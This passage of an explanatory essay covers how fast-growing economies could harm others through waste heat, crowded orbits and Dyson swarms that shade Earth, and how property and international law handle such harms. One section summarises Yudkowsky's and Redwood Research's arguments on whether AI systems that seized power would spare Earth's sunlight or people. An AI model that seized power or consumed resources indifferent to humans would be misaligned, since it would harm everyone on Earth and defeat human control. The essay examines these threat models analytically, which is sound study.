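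It is uncertain whether energy use will grow this much. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) describes a long dispute between those, often natural scientists, who hold that finite resources limit growth and those, often economists, who expect higher productivity and substitution to loosen the limits. An economy can also grow by producing better software or medicine with the same energy, though this would be harder for an economy that grew by building robots and factories.

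Fast growth would also leave little time to respond. The time between the first row and the second is 95 years at 2.3 per cent growth, but only eight years at 30 per cent. A community that kept its own energy use constant would suffer the same warming as everyone else, despite having caused almost none of it.

How much heat energy use adds to Earth depends partly on the source of the energy. Solar panels on the ground catch sunlight that would mostly have warmed Earth anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's idealised case, perfectly black panels add about 30 per cent as much heat as a reactor that supplies the same power. Energy beamed down from collectors in space lacks this advantage, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth.

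In Murphy's imagined dialogue between a physicist and an economist, the economist asks whether technology could beam the waste heat elsewhere. The physicist replies that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is what remains after people have used such energy. A giant sunshade could cool the planet by blocking some sunlight, but crops need the light. Even blocking all sunlight would offset only as much waste heat as the energy Earth now absorbs from the sun.

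### Crowded orbits

Expansionists could avoid heating Earth by moving their machines into space. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a plan by the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites to serve as solar-powered data centres. About 17,000 satellites now operate in orbit. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, is waiting for a decision on its own orbital data centres.

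SpaceX's plan for a million orbital data center satellites raises a serious concern about crowding but only a minor one about warming. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across and generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Together they would generate up to 250 gigawatts, which is just over 1 per cent of the power people now use and about two-millionths of the sunlight Earth absorbs. They would also radiate most of their heat into space.

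Satellites in low orbit travel at about 7.5 kilometres a second, so even a loose bolt can wreck one. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, and the collision left roughly 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Each piece can cause another collision. If collisions produce debris faster than it falls out of orbit, it keeps accumulating even without new launches. This is called the *Kessler syndrome*, after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler, who described it with Burton Cour-Palais in 1978.

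The risk of collision grows faster than the number of satellites, because each new satellite can hit any of the others. With 60 times as many in the same region, there would be about 3,600 times as many close approaches. Working satellites can dodge each other, but if 1 per cent of a million failed in orbit, 10,000 could no longer do so.

Debris stays in orbit longer at greater heights. The thin air a few hundred kilometres up slows it, so pieces at 500 kilometres usually fall within years or decades. Near 1,000 kilometres, where some of the satellites would go, debris can remain for centuries. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for heights below 600 kilometres, and the company must file a final plan before going higher. SpaceX has promised to test satellites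 at low altitude before raising them, which would catch those that fail immediately but not those that fail years later.

The licence encourages haste because SpaceX can lose it unless 100,000 satellites are working by November 2035 and all one million by November 2040. SpaceX may never deploy that many. It warned investors that orbital data centres rely on "unproven" technologies and might not make commercial sense (Ziady, *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*).

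Some effects would also reach people who never go to space. According to Ziady, the American Astronomical Society, which opposed the plan, expects the satellites to appear very bright and to disturb sensitive instruments with radio emissions and waste heat. Existing satellites already cause such problems. In 2025 Dylan Grigg and colleagues reported more than 112,000 radio signals from about 1,800 of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, some at frequencies that governments protect for astronomy. Alejandro Borlaff and colleagues estimated the same year that 560,000 satellites would leave trails on more than a third of Hubble Space Telescope images.

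Satellites also leave metal in the air when they burn up. In 2023 the atmospheric chemist Daniel Murphy and colleagues found aluminium and other metals from spacecraft in about 10 per cent of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. After a SpaceX rocket stage burned up in February 2025, Robin Wing and colleagues measured about ten times the usual amount of lithium nearly 100 kilometres above northern Germany. If each of the million satellites weighed a tonne and lasted five years, 200,000 tonnes would fall back every year, more than ten times what meteors are thought to bring. Scientists do not yet know how much this would affect the ozone layer or the climate.

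For a village, the damage might amount to a brighter night sky and worse weather forecasts. A slower-growing country that hoped to launch satellites later could lose more, because the lower orbits might become too dangerous to use. It could probably still reach its ITU-reserved position, which is about 36,000 kilometres up, far above the crowded orbits, because a rocket crosses those orbits in minutes.

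### Collectors around the Sun

SpaceX's application describes the data centres as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Such a civilisation can use all the energy of its star. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so nearly all of that energy would come from light that now misses the planet. A swarm of collectors around a star is usually called a *Dyson sphere*.

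Collectors between Earth and the Sun would shade Earth. By the formula above, losing 1 per cent of its sunlight would cool Earth by about 0.7°C, and losing half would cool it by about 46°C, not counting the further cooling as ice spread and reflected more sunlight. If the number of collectors doubled every year, the loss could grow from 3 per cent to half in four years. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart relies on this kind of growth.

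The builders could leave a gap for Earth, but because the Sun is so wide, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people on Earth to see the whole disc. The gap would take up roughly 0.0014 per cent of the swarm, which is 30,000 times Earth's own share of the light, although collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed Earth. The gap would also have to follow Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun every 88 days, so it would have to turn edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. A broken collector could not turn, so Earth's daylight would depend on somebody maintaining the swarm.

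Building the swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would expose Earth to the swarm's waste heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that collectors which use their power on the spot, for instance for computing, must eventually radiate it all away as heat. Some of this infrared light would reach Earth, at night as well as during the day.

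Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates how large a swarm of solar panels could be without making Earth too hot. His example orbits beyond Mars, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, and according to pv magazine its panels would cover 22 per cent of a sphere at that distance. It would convert 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity, about 780 billion times the power people use today, and warm Earth by less than 3°C. The swarm's owner would get the electricity, while everyone on Earth would experience warming similar to that now expected from greenhouse gases.

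Accounts conflict on whether life on Earth could survive a complete Dyson sphere beyond Earth's orbit. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm there would warm the planet by 140°C, whereas pv magazine reports that a sphere there would not endanger life. Peters's own summary is that life could persist only if the sphere were beyond Earth's orbit, and that Earth would still need a system to control its temperature. Even an owner with secure title to land would then have to trust whoever ran that system.

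A more distant possibility is that somebody would use the Sun as raw material. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Nobody knows how to take a star apart, but dismantling the Sun would end Earth's sunlight even if nobody came to Earth.

### Would anyone spare Earth its sunlight?

In the 2024 Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent machine would not let sunlight through to Earth, because needing only a little of it does not give the machine a reason to spare it. Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77 of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, and Arnault will not send $77 to anyone who asks.

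People might try to pay for the light, but the machine might gain more by using it, as with the office cleaner's land in the earlier example. Yudkowsky compares people to horses, which owners sent to glue factories after cars arrived because the work horses could still do did not always cover the cost of their hay.

He also expects at least one AI system to try to capture all the sunlight. If a company's system stopped at a single solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another system. The restraint of many other actors would therefore not protect Earth if one expansionist could build the swarm alone.

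The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the solar system is so large that even machines indifferent to humans would be safe. He accepts that a machine that cared about humans could keep everyone alive with a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Readers objected to the comparison in a discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or about 0.1 per cent of his wealth. That is roughly two million times the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth needs. This shows that rich people give away small fractions of their wealth, but Arnault chooses the causes, so his generosity does little for any particular stranger.

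A second objection was that Earth would be asking to keep sunlight it already has, not to receive a gift. Most people think taking $77 from someone is worse than refusing to give it, and respect for property depends on that difference. But the difference could affect a machine only if it saw the sunlight as Earth's. A builder of collectors near Mercury could reply that it had only taken unowned sunlight before anyone else did.

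Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how much AI systems that had seized power would give up by sparing people. Keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial growth by less than a month. Preserving Earth would mean giving up more, but probably still less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Very weak motives, such as slight concern for people or a deal with someone else who cared, could therefore be enough. The post still guesses that, after such a takeover, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of industrial growth killing a large fraction of people. It calls these numbers very speculative.

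Both arguments can be right, since Yudkowsky asks what a completely indifferent machine would do and Redwood Research doubts that machines would be completely indifferent. Even a machine that cared slightly about human survival might not care enough to keep people alive. One reader imagined a machine willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival in an economy that was taking Earth apart, where air and food would cost far more.

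A patient owner also needs more than survival, because expansion elsewhere could destroy its valley while leaving the owner alive. Redwood Research notes that a machine with a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep people alive in shelters.

The post says weak motives would not protect Earth if the machines were impatient, or if they were in an industrial race and could not coordinate. If the first to arrive takes everything, as in Hanson's race between the stars, a racer that delayed a month to protect Earth could lose most of its prize, even if the racers as a group lost almost nothing. Dividing the prize in advance, if that ended the race, would therefore reduce what each racer loses by sparing Earth.

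Factories built on Earth in the race could also overheat the planet long before a Dyson swarm was large enough to dim the Sun.

### Speculative extremes

Some possible accidents would spread by themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 of tiny machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they touch. If a one-gram machine and its copies doubled in total mass every day and nothing slowed them, they would outweigh all living things after about two months.

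Nobody has built such a machine, and natural limits would slow its spread. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, but they run out of food or get eaten. Copying also releases heat. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that machines converting all life on Earth would take about 20 months if they warmed the planet by no more than 4°C, so people could detect a faster outbreak by its heat. An owner with defensive machines might survive an outbreak, but a community that refused all such technology would depend on its neighbours' defences.

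Vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space, is even more speculative. Measurements of known particles suggest that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, physicists expect it to last far longer than the present age of the universe before it decays naturally. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays had already collided with more energy than any particle accelerator could produce, without triggering it. An actor would probably have to create conditions that do not occur in nature to cause vacuum decay, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

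A collapse would spread at almost the speed of light, so no warning could arrive much before it did. Because it would also kill the actor that caused it, an expansionist would have no selfish reason to start one on purpose, but it might threaten to, or start one by accident.

### How far each effect reaches

| Effect | What it reaches | Does distance weaken it? | Could the owner shield itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
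| Waste heat on Earth | The area around the source, then the whole planet | Local heat fades within kilometres, but global warming does not | It can cool buildings but not a valley |
| Orbital debris | Satellites at similar heights | Yes, though debris lasts longer in higher orbits | Partly, by dodging large pieces and armouring against small ones |
| Bright or noisy satellites | Telescopes and people below them | Higher satellites are fainter but stay in sunlight for longer | Hardly, except by moving telescopes far from Earth |
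| Metals from re-entry | The upper atmosphere worldwide | Little, because winds spread them | No |
| Shade from collectors | Anything behind them | Small collectors matter less further away, but a complete swarm blocks the light at any distance | Only with another source of light and heat |
| Infrared from collectors | Planets inside or near the swarm | Yes, if the swarm is far away or has large gaps | Partly, with a planet-sized cooling system |
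| Self-copying machines (speculative) | Places with usable material and energy | Empty space would slow them | Perhaps, with defensive machines |
| Vacuum decay (speculative) | Everything it can catch | No, but the expansion of the universe keeps very distant places out of reach | No |

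## Can law prevent or price harm that crosses boundaries?

Landowners can do little to shield a valley from heat or shade, so they need a rule that makes the people causing it stop or pay. Title to land alone does not provide that rule. A farmer's deed covers the soil inside the fence, but the crop also needs rain, bees and sunlight from outside. Courts have disagreed about how much sunlight an owner can demand.

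### Rights to sunlight

Buildings in England and Wales generally have no right to light. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, explains in *Rights to Light* (2014) that an owner can acquire one by agreement with a neighbour or, more often, by long use. Lawyers traditionally call the right acquired by long use, usually 20 years, *ancient lights*. It protects light that reaches a window across a neighbour's land, and only as much as the room needs for ordinary purposes. A wheat field cannot acquire the right because it has no windows.

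In 2010 an English court enforced a right to light by ordering a developer to demolish two floors that it had already rented out. The building still stands, but the case alarmed developers because neighbours could now use the threat of demolition to demand large sums. The Law Commission proposed allowing developers to require neighbours to say within a fixed time whether they would ask a court to stop construction.

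Courts sometimes award damages instead of ordering demolition. Gatehouse Chambers' *Rights to Light after Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd* (2025) describes a case in which a 19-storey London office block darkened two nearby flats. The judge found that the block infringed the flat owners' rights. But he thought demolition would do disproportionate harm to the developer and its tenants, so he awarded the owners £350,000 and £500,000. These sums were his estimate of what reasonable parties would have agreed for giving up the rights.

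American courts rejected ancient lights. In the 1950s the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach began a 14-storey addition that would shade the pool of the neighbouring Eden Roc on winter afternoons. A trial judge stopped the work on the principle that nobody may use property to injure another. In *Fountainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed his decision. It held that owners must avoid injuring their neighbours' legal rights, and that the Eden Roc had no legal right to sunlight. It also held that a useful building would be lawful even if the Fontainebleau had built it partly out of spite.

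Wisconsin's highest court later took a different view in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982). Glenn Prah had built a solar-heated house, and his neighbour Richard Maretti planned a house that would shade its collectors. The court ruled that blocking sunlight could be a *nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a neighbour's use of land, but did not decide whether Maretti's house was one. The judges explained that earlier courts had valued sunlight only for comfort and lighting, and had feared that protecting it would slow the growth of towns. They thought that by 1982 rapid development mattered less and sunlight had become a source of energy. Courts might return to the older reasoning if a future economy were growing very fast.

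The Wisconsin statute *Obstruction of solar or wind energy system* now makes it a nuisance to put up a structure that interferes with a neighbour's existing solar collector. A related law exempts obstructions that already stood, or had a building permit, before the owner installed the collector, according to the University of Wisconsin Extension's *Solar and wind access statutes* (2012). These laws favour whoever builds first, so a community that had not yet decided what to do with its sunlight would get no protection from them.

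### Consent or compensation

The flat owners in London wanted the court to protect their light in one way, but the court chose another. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave the two methods their usual names. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants to take or destroy what an owner is entitled to must first get the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they may take or destroy it without consent if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets.

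The law can also forbid a sale. Calabresi and Melamed suggest this might suit some kinds of pollution, because people today could otherwise sell clean air that later generations will need.

They also describe a less familiar rule, under which neighbours may stop a polluter but must compensate it for its loss. This might be fair if the factory was there before the houses. It would be a poor rule for a patient owner, who would have to pay a richer neighbour to stop blocking its sunlight.

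### What bargaining can achieve

Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Factory smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping the smoke harms the factory, so the economic question is which harm is greater. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the more valuable outcome no matter which of them held the legal right.

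Suppose an activity is worth 100 to one party and does 60 of damage to another. If the harmed owner can forbid it, the active party can pay the owner between 60 and 100 for permission, which leaves both better off. If the active party needs no permission, the owner would pay at most 60 to stop the activity, which is less than the 100 it is worth. The activity goes ahead under either rule.

| Rule | Active party's gain | Harmed owner's gain or loss |
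|---|---|---|
| Property rule, with consent bought for 80 | 20 | +20 |
| Liability rule, with damages of 60 | 40 | 0 |
| No protection | 100 | −60 |

The combined gain is 40 under every rule, but the rule determines who gets it. If the activity were worth only 40, it would stop under every rule, provided that an unprotected owner could pay between 40 and 60 to stop it. An unprotected owner with only 30 to spend would suffer the damage. Coase also noticed that a cattle rancher might enlarge his herd just to make a neighbouring farmer pay more to limit it. An expansionist could similarly plan to build collectors just to make others pay it to leave gaps.

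The most valuable outcome may also require the harmed party to leave. In one of Coase's examples, a farmer makes a profit of $2 from a field where a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he saves money by paying the farmer, say, $2.50 to leave the field uncultivated. This suits a farmer who cares only about money, but not a community that wants to keep farming there.

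A liability rule can permit losses that money cannot replace. If a court values a valley at 60 but its owners would not give it up for 500, the rule allows another party to destroy it for an activity worth 100. That party gains 40 after paying damages, while the owners lose at least 440 by their own valuation. A property rule would prevent this because the other party could not offer enough to get the owners' consent.

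Suppose 10,000 firms each gain 0.01 from an activity that does 0.015 of damage to one owner's property. Together they gain 100 and do 150 of damage, so stopping would produce a net gain of 50. But if suing or negotiating with each firm costs 0.02, more than the damage that firm does, the owner has no reason to start. Coase accepted that regulation might work better when smoke affects many people, though he warned that regulation has its own costs.

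Property rules, which require the owner's consent, also work poorly when many people are affected. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a polluter who needs the consent of 10,000 neighbours. Even if the polluter would gain more than the neighbours would lose, some neighbours may hold out for a larger payment and block the deal. A rule that required everyone on Earth to consent to a swarm of solar collectors would give about eight billion people a veto. Governments would be unlikely to accept such a rule, so small owners might get only compensation.

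In 2015 a Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, asked a German court to make the energy company RWE pay about 0.5 per cent of the cost of protecting his town from flooding by a glacial lake, because RWE had caused roughly that share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. Almost ten years later, the appeal court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle, but rejected his claim because it estimated only about a 1 per cent chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years.

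Liability deters harm less when the harmed owner may be unable to collect damages. If the owner has a 30 per cent chance of collecting damages of 60, the active party expects to pay only 18. It will then go ahead with an activity worth 20 to it, even though the damage is three times as large.

### Claims between states

States face this last problem whenever harm crosses a border, because they can usually refuse to appear before an international court. In the 1920s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The smelter's owner tried to buy the right to send smoke over the farms, but Washington barred foreigners from owning such interests in land. Canadian courts would not normally hear claims about damage to land abroad. The two governments therefore took over the dispute.

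Canada paid $350,000 for the earlier damage, and a tribunal later awarded another $78,000, far less than the United States had claimed. In its final decision, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence shows the injury. It also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to record them.

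*Trail Smelter* is still a leading precedent for claims between states over pollution. But it concerned one large chimney a few miles from the border, and both governments had agreed to accept the result. Canada also had some interest in the principle, since smoke from Detroit drifted into Ontario.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on Earth's surface, even if nobody was careless. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

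The convention requires proof of fault for damage in space. The owner of a habitat near Mars would have to show whose debris caused the damage and that this neighbour had been careless with it. It is unclear whether the convention covers shade, since it was written with crashes in mind. If the states cannot settle, either can request a claims commission, but its award is binding only if they have agreed to be bound.

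### The climate opinion

Greenhouse gases combine almost every difficulty in Coase's argument. They come from billions of sources and cause losses that money cannot replace, and no court can make every state pay. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. The court answered in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion that all 15 judges supported.

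The International Court of Justice found that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the judges rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that climate treaties alone defined their obligations, so a state cannot escape the duty just by leaving a treaty. Remedies for a breach can include restoring what was lost and paying compensation. The judges also thought it possible to work out one state's contribution among many, but a claimant would still have to link that contribution to its own loss.

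Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes that the court's opinion is not legally binding. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, do not accept the court's general jurisdiction, so an island state could not simply sue them there. The United States left the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, in January 2026.

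National courts can sometimes do more. That same month, a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered it to set binding emissions targets. Bonaire's residents could sue the state in its own courts, an option most islanders do not have.

Governments have also set up a fund for climate damage, but contributions are voluntary. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they agreed that its article on such losses gives no basis for liability or compensation.

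### Tuvalu

Nobody disputes that Tuvalu belongs to its people. The country has about 11,000 people and 26 square kilometres of land, most of it two or three metres above the sea. NASA scientists estimated in 2023 that by 2050 much of the land would lie below today's average high tide. Tuvaluans have caused almost none of the warming that is raising the sea. They could lose the use of their land without an invasion or a forced sale, because other countries' economies grew.

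Legal title may outlast the islands. The court held in its climate opinion that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses a constituent element such as territory (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23 July 2025*, 2025). Tuvalu earns much of its public revenue by licensing foreign boats to fish in roughly 750,000 square kilometres of ocean. A Tuvaluan government abroad might keep that income, but the money could not replace the villages.

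Under the Falepili Union, a treaty in force since August 2024, Australia recognises that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite rising seas and allows up to 280 Tuvaluans a year to settle in Australia. About 8,750 people, including family members, registered for the first ballot, held in 2025. At 280 a year, it would take about 39 years for 11,000 people to move.

In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with any other country, including on policing, ports and telecommunications. Australia also promises to help after a disaster or an attack if Tuvalu asks. Either country can end the treaty with a year's notice. Under the treaty, Tuvalu gives up some of its independence and its people gain a safe place to go, but no emitter has to pay for the damage.

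### Protections agreed beforehand

Tuvalu had to negotiate after much of the harm had become unavoidable. Patient owners would be better off securing limits before anyone builds the collectors or factories, while the builders still need their agreement.

A *sunlight guarantee* could forbid anyone from reducing the light that reaches a holding by more than, say, 0.2 per cent. Unlike Wisconsin's laws, it should cover light that the owner does not yet use. The Sun's own output varies by about 0.1 per cent over its 11-year cycle, so inspectors would need one instrument inside the swarm and another beside the holding to tell a dimmer Sun from a shadow. They would also need a public register of every collector's orbit to identify who had cast a shadow. A guarantee works best as a property rule, because damages would not help people much once their crops had frozen.

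A *heat cap* could limit how much energy people release on Earth. A cap of 0.1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would allow about six times today's energy use and, by the earlier formula, limit warming from waste heat to about 0.07°C. Governments could divide the total into permits and give some to patient owners, who could sell them or leave them unused. Meters could record the fuel and electricity entering large sites, and satellites could look for unexplained heat.

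The world has kept to a similar limit before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But substitutes for these chemicals were fairly cheap, while an expansionist might have no substitute for energy. Waste heat is also less distinctive than a banned gas, so small sources would be easier to hide.

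*Compulsory insurance* would help when a builder could not pay for the damage it might do. Suppose a project is worth 3 to a builder and has a 10 per cent chance of causing 60 of damage, but the builder owns only 20. It would go ahead because it would expect to lose only 2 in damages, although the expected harm is 6. If it had to insure against the full 60, the premium would be at least 6, so it would not go ahead. The insurer would need to inspect the project, and someone independent would have to record the holding's condition before work began.

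An insurance policy could pay automatically whenever sunlight fell below an agreed level, so the owner would not have to prove who was responsible. Several Caribbean governments already buy hurricane insurance that pays according to measured wind or rain. They can rely on it because a hurricane strikes only a few islands at a time and leaves the insurers' other business intact. If a swarm of collectors dimmed the Sun for the whole planet, every policy would fall due at once, and the insurers would suffer the same loss of sunlight.
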